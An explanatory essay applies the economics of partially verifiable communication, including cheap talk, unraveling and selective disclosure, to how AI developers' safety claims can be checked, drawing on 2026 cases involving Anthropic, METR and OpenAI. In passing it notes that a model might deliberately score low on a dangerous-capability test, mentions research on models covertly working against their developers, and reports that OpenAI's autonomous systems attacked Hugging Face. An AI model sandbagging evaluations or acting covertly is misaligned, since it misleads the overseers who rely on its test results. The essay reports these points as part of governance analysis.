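# How partially verifiable communication changes strategy among AI developers, states and AI agents

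## What is partially verifiable communication?

In partially verifiable communication, the listener can check some of a claim, or can check it with some probability, and has to take the rest on trust. Economists have studied it since the 1980s with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. For example, an employer can check a job applicant's diploma but has to trust her promise to work hard. Similarly, governments, customers and rivals can check only some of an AI developer's claims about what its systems can do and how safe they are.

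In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is roughly the risk that its AI models act against their developers' intentions where much is at stake. Anthropic also described "Model 2", an AI model that it did not intend to release. Its staff used the model heavily, and the company said it did noticeably better on many internal tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic could run Model 2 to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the 186 pages moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

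METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw more, including a private version of the document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public could read that conclusion but check little of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

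### Players, types and beliefs

Game theorists describe such a situation with two players, a sender who makes a claim and a receiver who acts on it. Here the developer is the sender, and the receiver might be a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. The sender's type is the fact about itself that it knows and the receiver does not, such as how safe its AI model is. The receiver starts with a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible type, and revises that belief when a message arrives.

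Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe models pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time. Among the models that pass, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones three to one, so a pass raises the regulator's belief in safety from 50% to 75%. The regulator learns nothing from a press release saying the model is safe if developers of safe and unsafe models would both issue it, so the belief stays at 50%. Economists call this pooling, which means that different types of sender send the same message and the receiver cannot tell them apart.

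Whether the types pool depends on how each expects the receiver to interpret the message, and that interpretation depends on which types send it. An equilibrium is a set of mutually consistent strategies and beliefs. The sender cannot do better with another message, given how the receiver will respond, and the receiver cannot do better with another action, given its beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by the rules of probability. A game may have several equilibria, and the theory often doesn't determine which one real people would reach.

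### What each type is able to say

Economists classify communication by the messages each type of sender can send, where a sender's type is its true characteristic. M(t) denotes the set of messages available to type t. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, let this set vary with the sender's type, and Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, does the same to place the main cases on one scale. These economists had people such as managers and sellers in mind, but their general results also apply to regulators and AI developers.

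Suppose a developer can be one of three types: unsafe, middling or safe. In cheap talk, the set of messages available to each type, M(t), is the same for all three, so the unsafe developer can also say "safe", at no cost and with no risk that anyone will check.

With full verifiability, every type has some message that no other type can send, so each can prove exactly what it is, though it may choose to reveal less. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) treat a message as a list of possibilities that must include the true one. The safe developer can send "safe", "safe or middling", or a list of all three types, which amounts to silence. The unsafe developer cannot send "safe or middling", because that list leaves out the truth. Under some further conditions, receivers read silence as bad news until every type reveals itself, a chain of inference called unraveling.

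Verifiability is partial when some type has no message that sets it apart from all the others. For example, safe and middling developers might be able to pass an audit that unsafe ones cannot. Then M(unsafe) contains only silence, while M(middling) and M(safe) both contain silence and a certificate. The certificate shows that a developer is not unsafe. If a safe developer adds that it is much better than middling, that is cheap talk, because a middling developer can make the same claim.

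When the messages a party can send depend on its type, the revelation principle can fail. According to this principle, which designers of auctions and licensing schemes usually rely on, whatever a scheme can achieve can also be achieved by one in which everyone reports truthfully. Green and Laffont worked out for which message sets the principle holds. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, adapt an example of this failure from them. Suppose type 1 can pass as type 2, type 2 as type 3, and type 3 as type 1, and a regulator wants to license only types 1 and 2. (In the original the prize is a good, not a licence.) The regulator cannot license everyone who reports being type 1 or type 2, because type 3 would pass as type 1. It has to license only those who report being type 2, so type 1 must pass as type 2 to get a licence.

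### How much cheap talk can convey

A receiver that cannot check a sender's claims can still learn something from them if the two parties' interests overlap enough. In the equilibria of Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

An example with invented numbers shows why exact reports can't be credible. A developer's safety level s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The regulator chooses a degree of trust a and wants it to match s exactly, so its loss is (a − s)². The developer wants the regulator to think it is 0.1 safer than it really is, so its loss is (a − s − 0.1)². If the regulator believed every number it heard, a developer at 0.5 would report 0.6.

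Two coarse messages can survive. Let developers below some cutoff c say "low" and those above it say "high". On hearing "low" the regulator picks the middle of the lower interval, c/2, and on hearing "high" it picks (1 + c)/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff has to be indifferent between the two, or else developers near it would switch messages. Its preferred level of trust, c + 0.1, therefore lies halfway between the regulator's two choices:

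c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 0.3.

The regulator then chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like a trust level of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits to being "low" even though no inspector forces it to.

A third message does not fit. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course, derives the rule that with bias b, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. At a bias of 0.1 the difference is 0.4, so three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. With two intervals, the cutoff is 0.5 − 2b. It reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or higher the developer's words convey nothing.

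The single crude message cuts the regulator's average squared error from about 0.083 to about 0.031, and it also leaves the developer better off. But there is always another equilibrium, in which the developer babbles and the regulator ignores it, and the case for expecting the informative equilibrium depends on further assumptions about how people read messages. The favorable message, "high", is also the vaguer one, since it places a developer only within a range of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for "low".

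The example depends heavily on the assumption that the developer wants only slightly more trust than it deserves. That might hold if an accident after undeserved trust would ruin the company, but it fails for a developer that always prefers more trust, however much it deserves. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) explains why such a sender conveys nothing in the Crawford and Sobel setting. If two messages led to different actions, the sender would always send the one that led to the action it preferred. Many developers seeking permission to release a product probably have preferences closer to this, at least in the short run.

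Even then, there can be an exception when the facts have more than one dimension. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale. The seller can credibly say which good is better because it does not care which one the buyer takes, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer might credibly say which of two dangers is greater, even though nobody would believe its claim that both are small. This exception seems fragile, because Barton finds that such equilibria generally collapse once the sender has slight private preferences.

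### Four ways in which checking is partial

Checking helps where words fail, but it can fall short in several ways.

A receiver may be able to check only some attributes of what it cares about. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied senders who use several channels at once, where misreporting harms the sender on one channel but not on another. In AI, for example, a user today cannot tell whether an answer came from the model the provider names or from a cheaper substitute. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method by which a provider commits to one model and then proves that each answer came from it. The proof shows which model produced the answer, but not whether that model is safe. The method also has a high overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,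 its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times. That is still a large improvement on the state of the art as of February, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put at thousands of times slower than ordinary use.

Checks may also be probabilistic, like the test with pass rates of 90% and 30%. Ball and Kattwinkel give each type its own probability of passing each test and assume that anyone can fail on purpose. A good pianist can imitate a bad one, but not the reverse. A receiver can therefore reserve a reward for those who pass a test, but not for those who are unable to pass, because others would fail deliberately to collect it. Similarly, a test can show that an AI model has a dangerous capability. Many safety claims are that a model lacks such a capability, and a low score is much weaker evidence for this if the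 developer, or the model itself, gains from scoring low.

A sender may be silent because it has no evidence to show. A developer that publishes no result about some danger may be withholding a bad result or may never have run the test, and it may have no way to prove which. Escudé traces the study of this problem to work by Dye in 1985 and by Jung and Kwon in 1988. Because some silent senders have nothing to show, the receiver cannot conclude that a silent sender is hiding something, and this uncertainty benefits those that are.

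A sender can choose which evidence to show, even when every type could prove everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety is uniform between 0 and 1 and that a regulator approves any AI model whose expected safety is at least 0.55. Every developer whose model is above 0.2 proves only that its safety is at least 0.2. The average among these models is 0.6, so the regulator approves them all, including those between 0.2 and 0.55 that it would have refused had it known their exact safety. This is an equilibrium by Titova and Zhang's theorem. A developer with a model at 0.9 could prove more but has no reason to, because its model is already approved.

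The Anthropic case involved similar vagueness. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the August document described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

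Selection can start earlier, when the sender chooses what to investigate. In Escudé's model, the receiver cannot see what the sender investigated. If the sender can prove at least some good news, the receiver learns everything the sender learned in equilibrium. The sender instead influences the receiver by choosing what not to learn. For AI, this suggests asking which tests a developer chose to run as well as which results it published.

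### Which AI claims can outsiders check?

What an outsider can check depends heavily on the access the developer grants. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR saw more for its autumn assessment. Its list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), included training compute (the amount of computation used to build the models) and benchmark scores for internal models.

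The table applies the message-set definition to six common claims as things stood in late 2026. The sorting is a judgement and does not come from a published model.

| Claim | What someone can check | Who can check it | What stays cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Whether a rerun gives the same score | Anyone with access to a released model; invited evaluators before release | That the score predicts behaviour in real use, and that no worse results exist |
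| Compute used | Company records; in part, hardware evidence of what code ran on a chip | Evaluators with inside access | That the records leave nothing out |
| Weights evaluated (whether the tested model is the one in use) | A cryptographic proof tying answers to one set of weights, the numbers that make up the model | In principle any user; in practice few, since the method is a costly prototype | That the model with those weights is safe |
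| Unreleased capability | Internal scores, staff interviews, direct tests | Evaluators whom the developer admits | For the public, nearly everything beyond the evaluator's verdict |
| Intentions | Past words and actions, as indirect evidence | Anyone, for what is public | The intention itself |
| Future conduct | The text of a promise now, and later whether the developer kept it | Anyone, if both are public | The promise, unless something binds the developer to it |

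The hardware evidence in the compute row is remote attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that this lets a chip prove that nobody has tampered with the code running on it.

Claims about future conduct differ from the other claims because there is no fact yet to prove. A developer can prove today that certain weights produced a certain answer, but not that it will halt training next June. It can only enter an arrangement that penalizes it for breaking its word or prevents it from doing so, known as a commitment device. A published policy falls well short of that if its author can rewrite it. Anthropic's August document, for example, has a section on changes to the company's own safety policy, including an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

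The economic literature often treats verifiability and commitment as close substitutes, which can be misleading here. Titova and Zhang show that they are interchangeable for a sender when the receiver has only two actions and the possible facts are varied enough. But the commitment in their result is a rule about what the sender will disclose, fixed before it learns the facts. The result gives no reason to think that a developer able to prove its test scores has bound itself to stop when the scores get worse.

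## When does the ability to prove a claim force everyone to reveal?

A developer that can prove its test results may be forced to reveal them. If customers and regulators know that the proof exists but haven't seen it, they will tend to assume the worst. The classic statements of this unraveling argument are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Both are about sellers and buyers, and the example below applies the argument to AI developers.

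### The argument with five developers

Suppose five developers have safety levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its own level at no cost. A regulator knows this, but does not know which developer has which level. Its trust in each developer equals the safety level it expects that developer to have, and every developer wants as much trust as possible.

If all five stay silent, the regulator expects the average level, 3, from each of them. The developer at level 5 can get a trust of 5 by proving its level, so it does. The other four average 2.5, so the developer at level 4 now gains by proving its level too. That leaves levels 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the developer at level 3 also proves its level. The remaining two average 1.5, so the developer at level 2 does the same. Any developer that is still silent must be at level 1, and it gets a trust of 1 whether it speaks or not.

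These steps need not happen in sequence, because the same reasoning rules out every equilibrium with pooling, where developers at different levels send the same message, whether silence or a vague "at least 3". The regulator trusts each developer in such a group at the group's average level. The best member is above that average, so it would rather prove its level. Full revelation is stable if the regulator treats a silent developer as a 1 and a vague claim as the lowest level consistent with it, because then no developer gains by holding back.

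The regulator learns everything without the power to demand anything, but this argument depends on several conditions. Every developer must have evidence and be able to show it for free, and the regulator must know both. The regulator must assume the worst of any developer that stays silent. Developers must all want the regulator's belief to move in the same direction, so that it is clear what "the worst" means. The regulator must also reward a developer whenever its belief about that developer improves, even slightly, since otherwise the best developer in a group might gain nothing by setting itself apart.

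### When the evidence may not exist

Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, analyzed what happens when some senders have no evidence. Suppose developers' safety levels are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each developer has evidence of its level with probability p, and one without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Developers with evidence reveal it if their level is above some threshold t and otherwise stay silent.

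The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their average level is 1/2. A share pt have evidence of a level below t, and their average is t/2. The regulator's expectation on meeting silence is therefore

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this expression equals t. Rearranging gives

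pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

The threshold is 0.41 when half of developers have evidence, 0.24 when 90% do, and 0.09 when 99% do. Even when only 1% lack evidence, the worst 9% of those who have it can stay silent. The total share of silent developers equals s, so at p = 0.99, 10% of developers are silent although only 1% have no evidence. The regulator knows that 90% of the silent developers are hiding a bad result, but it can't distinguish them from those who have no evidence.

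That innocent developer bears much of the harm, because its expected safety is 0.5 but the regulator's level of trust in it is only 0.09. In practice, this would give a small AI developer a strong reason to pay for tests, if it could afford them.

### When disclosure is costly

Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 still assumed that everyone has evidence, but made showing it costly. An AI developer might have to pay an auditor, or its rivals might learn something from a published result. Call the cost c, in the same units as trust. A developer at the threshold t gets t − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets t/2, the average of everyone below it. Setting these equal gives t = 2c, so at a cost of 0.1 the bottom fifth of developers stay silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even a perfectly safe developer would gain nothing by disclosing, so nobody does.

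The two obstacles reinforce each other. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation that combines them. If 90% of developers hold evidence and disclosure costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.35, compared with 0.24 for missing evidence alone and 0.20 for the cost alone. They then treat both obstacles as a disclosure cost that only the sender knows, with missing evidence counting as an infinite cost. This helps explain why firms sometimes publish bad news, since a firm with bad news and a low cost may disclose while a better firm with a high cost stays silent. In a sample of company managers' earnings forecasts, the researchers found many negative surprises, which the classic models without random costs cannot explain.

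They also show that every sender may reveal even when disclosure has a cost, contrary to a common belief. The best silent developer's gain from disclosing is the gap between its own safety level and the average among silent developers. If safety levels are uniformly distributed from zero and developers below t stay silent, this gap is t/2. It shrinks toward zero as the silent group gets smaller, so it eventually falls below the cost of disclosure, and the remaining developers stay silent. If extremely bad cases are common enough, the gap can stay larger than the cost however small the group becomes, and everyone reveals. By analogy, a regulator that thinks a silent developer may be hiding a catastrophic danger puts much more pressure on developers to publish than one that expects only modest differences between them.

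*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, a receiver can be worse off with more senders or with better information from elsewhere. If a developer with good results expects others to reveal the truth anyway, it has less reason to pay to disclose those results. If concealment is costly instead, for example because developers are fined for hiding results, each sender tends to disclose more when others do.

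### When silence has no worst interpretation

Sometimes all types prefer silence, and then it is hard to say what the receiver should infer from it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives the example of a centrist incumbent who knows whether the times call for a left-wing or a right-wing successor. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from a challenger who suits the times, 0 from one who does not, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. She keeps him if she knows nothing, but replaces him if she learns which challenger suits the times.

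In one equilibrium, the incumbent reveals everything and loses. This requires a voter who hears nothing to be at least 90% sure that the times call for one particular side. But the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet whichever side the times call for, so this belief is arbitrary. Gieczewski and Titova propose a test that rules out such equilibria, leaving only those in which the incumbent stays silent.

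A developer may be in a similar position if it knows which of two dangers its AI model poses and a regulator would restrict the model once it learned which safeguard to require. The developer's silence is then not evidence of either danger. Silence also has no single worst interpretation for a developer that wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is weak.

### Approve or block

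Regulators often choose between a few options, such as approving an AI model or blocking it. A developer well above the bar then gains nothing by proving how far above it is, as in the earlier example with an approval bar of 0.55. Titova and Zhang contrast this with the older models, in which a buyer can choose any quantity and so buys a little more for each small improvement in quality.

Adding a third option does not remove the problem, and the pooling can take odd forms. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a product's quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A buyer takes the product with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise nothing. The seller earns 1 from the product with the add-on and 0.5 from the product alone. If he always revealed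 the quality, he would earn 0.375 on average.

The seller earns 0.5625 in his best equilibrium. He sends the same message when quality is above 11/16 and when it is between 1/4 and 5/16. Average quality across these cases is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle, even though she would buy nothing if she knew the quality was 0.3. A seller with an excellent product loses nothing by sending the same message as a seller with a poor one, because he sells the bundle either way.

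The same game also has an equilibrium with full revelation, and others in between. In theory, then, approve-or-block decisions allow vagueness but do not necessarily lead to it. A regulator that wanted more disclosure could reward each further step of proven safety, for example with a wider release or lighter monitoring.

### Many tests and one published result

Developers usually run more tests than they publish. In the earlier example, safe models passed the test 90% of the time and unsafe models 30%, so a single pass raised the regulator's belief in safety from 50% to 75%. Suppose the developer can run the test several times in private, with independent results, and show one pass. If the regulator knows there were three attempts, a pass raises its belief only to 60%. With ten attempts, a pass raises it only to 51%, because almost any unsafe model will pass at least once. Failing to show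 a pass becomes stronger evidence against safety, and after three attempts it lowers the regulator's belief to about 0.3%.

A regulator that knows the number of attempts can make this correction. Uncertainty about the number is harder to handle, and *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies that problem. In its model, a sender announces a test and publishes the result. It can then run more tests in secret and publish the results it likes. If the receiver knows the most tests the sender could run, the secrecy does no harm, because the sender can use up its remaining capacity on meaningless tests and publish them all to prove that it has hidden nothing.

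If the receiver doesn't know that maximum, the sender may be unable to prove it has stopped. In the paper's example, a receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender wants the highest. Suppose the public test leaves the receiver thinking that good and bad are equally likely, which leads to action 2. The sender could secretly run a test that reveals the truth and publish the result only if it is good. A good result would get the sender action 3. After a bad result, it would stay silent and still get action 2 if the receiver suspected nothing. But a receiver who foresees this becomes suspicious when the sender publishes nothing more. For some degrees of uncertainty about the sender's capacity, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than if it could have committed to running no further tests.

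A developer is not tempted to run hidden tests once it has received the best possible response to its public result. Hidden tests are therefore most harmful when results are middling and the developer could still gain from better ones.

Legal duties to publish may not be enough to make everyone reveal their results. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 drug trials whose results were due to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9% had results reported within the required year.

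### When the option to disclose leaves the sender worse off

The ability to prove claims can leave senders worse off as a group. In the earlier example, developers pay 0.1 to disclose. If nobody could prove anything, the regulator would trust every developer at 0.5, and none would pay. When disclosure is possible, average trust is still 0.5, because the regulator is right on average, but four fifths of developers now pay 0.1 each. Every developer below 0.6 ends up worse off, including many that disclose.

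Disclosure can hurt the sender, even when it is free, if the receiver uses the information to take the sender's gains. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies a buyer who can prove how much she values a product before a monopolist sets a price. If she proves her exact value, the seller charges that amount and she gains nothing.

Suppose the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without disclosure, the seller charges 1/2 and the buyer's average gain is 1/8. With disclosure, there is an equilibrium in which every buyer reveals her value and the seller charges her exactly that. The seller assumes that a silent buyer has the highest value and charges her 1, so no buyer can do better by staying silent, and all of them gain nothing. In another equilibrium, buyers prove only that their value lies in a range, such as 1/2 to 1 or 1/4 to 1/2, and the seller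 charges the bottom of that range. Their average gain is then 1/6, which is more than they get without disclosure. The option to disclose can therefore hurt or help buyers, depending on which equilibrium they reach.

Ali and colleagues apply the result to insurance and find that, in some equilibria, customers who can disclose their risk are worse off than if they could not. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers would in effect have to reveal them. An AI developer would face the same danger with any counterparty that could adjust its terms based on what it learned, such as a chip supplier that could raise its price. A state that proves a claim to a hostile state may also expose a weak point.

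### How people behave in experiments

People are often less sceptical than the unraveling argument requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information or say nothing. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. The economists also asked both sides what they believed. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they seem to have understood the receivers' mistake and taken advantage of it.

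*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on selected results. In its experiment, 414 students in New York played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver. In each round an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn 45% of the balls were marked A and 10% were marked D. The yellow urn had these two shares reversed, with B and C in between in both urns. The sender saw the urn's color and several balls drawn from it. She could show some of those balls to the receiver but could not fake any. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

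The experiment had six versions. Senders could show at most one ball in some versions and at most three in the others. They chose from exactly that many balls, from 10, or from 50. Receivers knew these numbers, and everyone saw the truth after each round. The results here come from the last 15 rounds.

Where senders had no spare balls, they showed 66% of the balls they could have shown in the one-ball version and 63% in the three-ball version, below the theoretical minimums of 78% and 73%. Compared with the best guess given what senders actually did, receivers who saw nothing guessed 10 points too high on a 100-point scale in the one-ball version and 15 points too high in the three-ball version.

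Hiding almost vanished when senders had 10 or 50 balls, because they usually had something good to show. Receivers only partly allowed for this. Those who saw a single A guessed 82% when it was the only ball drawn, which was correct, and 64% when the sender had picked it from 50. If every sender had shown her best ball, the right answer in the second case would have been close to 50%, since even a yellow urn almost always yields an A in 50 draws. Across the versions with spare balls, receivers who saw a full set of balls guessed between 5 and 12 points too high.

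Extreme selection caused a large loss of information. The correlation between the urn's true color and the receiver's guess was 0.59 when senders had three balls and could show all of them, but 0.15 when they could show three out of 50. When they could show three out of 10, it was 0.62, so a moderate amount of choice caused no visible loss. In theory, this is because a sender who still shows weak balls after choosing from 10 gives strong evidence that the urn is yellow.

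Senders were also more honest than the theory predicts. In the version with three balls out of 50, about 17% of them avoided showing misleadingly good balls when the urn was yellow. These senders earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who played the standard strategy. How far this carries over to companies is doubtful, since they have far more at stake than people in an experiment that paid about $30.

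These results suggest that mandatory disclosure is less useful than one might expect. In a simulation of the one-ball version without spare balls, forcing senders to show the ball raised the correlation only from 0.32 to at most 0.34, partly because scrupulous senders had been using silence to signal bad news. When senders had spare balls, requiring them to show a fixed number would have changed little, since they already showed nearly all they could. Farina and colleagues are more hopeful about requiring more evidence. When senders had 10 balls, going from one ball to three raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. But there was no gain when they had 50, which suggests that asking for a few more results won't help much if a developer has run a great many tests.

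People also seem to overlook what a partial disclosure leaves out. In the laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more bad news when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a missing attribute. Receivers did not become more suspicious.

Regulators have more expertise and more at stake than students, so they may well do better. But the students learned the truth after every round and knew how many balls the sender had. A regulator may wait years to learn what a silent developer was hiding, and may never learn how many tests it ran.

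### Predictions for AI developers

The table applies these general results to AI. None of the models or experiments behind it was about AI developers.

| What fails | What AI developers would do | What would increase the pressure to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers have no evidence | Those with bad results keep quiet and pass for developers that never ran the test | Proof that a test took place, even without its result |
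| Disclosure is costly | Developers with good results publish; middling ones join the bad ones in silence when the cost is high | Cheaper ways to disclose, such as showing results only to an auditor |
| Silence has no worst interpretation | Developers stay vague about which danger is greatest, or about how capable their models are | Questions narrow enough that everyone agrees which answer is bad |
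| The decision is to approve or block | Developers prove that they clear the bar, and little more | Rewards that rise with each step of proven safety |
| Nobody knows how many tests a developer ran | Published scores look better than typical ones, and honest developers struggle to show that theirs are not selected | Public registration of tests before they begin, with a duty to report all of them |
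| The receiver can exploit what it learns | Developers resist disclosure to parties that set their prices or terms | Limits on how the receiver may use the information |
| Receivers trust silence too much | Developers withhold more than they would from a fully sceptical audience | Prompt feedback on what silent developers turned out to be hiding |

Some of these explanations lead to different predictions, so data could help separate them. If silence comes mainly from missing evidence, it should become rarer as a test becomes standard, though the threshold formula implies a slow decline. If developers stay silent to avoid helping rivals, standard tests will make little difference, and developers should be much more willing to show results privately than to publish them.

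Anthropic's redactions from METR's autumn assessment fit the second pattern better, since METR saw the evidence and the public did not. Because METR disclosed the redactions, readers know the evidence exists, and Anthropic can't pretend it has none. They still can't tell whether Anthropic withheld the material because publication would be harmful in itself or because the contents were unfavorable. METR's staff, who have seen it, can judge this much better.

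## How checkable are AI developers' claims today?

If unraveling worked well among AI developers, they would publish precise claims and whatever outsiders need to check them. Most published claims fall well short of this.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (ICML 2026) examines whether readers could validate developers' claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the context of the test.

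Suppose a developer writes that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. Readers don't know what counts as dangerous, how many attempts the testers made at each request, or what the requests were. The developer could explain the first two in a few more sentences, but publishing the requests might help people misuse other models.

A claim that fails Chaudhury's rubric may still be true, and the audit was a small proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the verifiable share of all claims developers publish could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit, had a similar result. It rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The claims came from 68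 model cards (documents that describe a model) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project, so not all of them were the developers' own.

Even a precise claim may go beyond its evidence. Stanford HAI, a research institute, suggests asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. It warns, for example, against inferring a broad ability from a model's answers to Mathematical Olympiad questions.

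### Transparency scores, filings and incident reports

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed many questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

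The index measures disclosure, and much of what it rewards is still hard to check. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out. A developer can earn that point by describing its own conduct.

Companies' reports to investors about AI are mostly favorable. For *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings, which US public companies use to announce significant events. The filings came from 1,741 companies and were made between November 2022 and September 2025. They rarely mentioned safety, and an AI model classified 66.6% of the 7,440 filings with enough text as positive, 18.4% as negative and 15.1% as neutral.

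This is only weak evidence for a model in which companies publish good news and withhold bad news. Many of the filings announce commercial agreements, which are usually good news, and nobody knows how many bad events went unreported. The sample also provides little information about the leading AI developers, because large technology companies made up only 0.34% of the filers, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no duty to file.

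Developers publish some bad news. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and began rolling out a process for reporting such problems internally, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). The public knew by then that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company has less to gain from hiding incidents when readers already suspect there are more, so the pressure to reveal may have led OpenAI to disclose these.

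### Who controls an outside evaluation?

A developer that won't publish its evidence can show it to an outside evaluator, who then publishes a verdict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company let METR in because it cannot publish all its safety-relevant information, some of which would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

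In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access." On November 16, the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers; and Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal workings.

The terms differ among the four. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by a team of six. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms for Apollo Research and METR. OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety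 assessors should test*, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | Broad access gives METR room to pursue its own | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope; METR sets its own priorities within one large training run |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, for any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but in Apollo Research's case not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
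| Who can delay? | METR published its November assessment a week after its stay ended | OpenAI wants time to fix problems first |
| Who can veto? | Anthropic has no veto over conclusions | OpenAI has no general veto, but some subjects are off limits |

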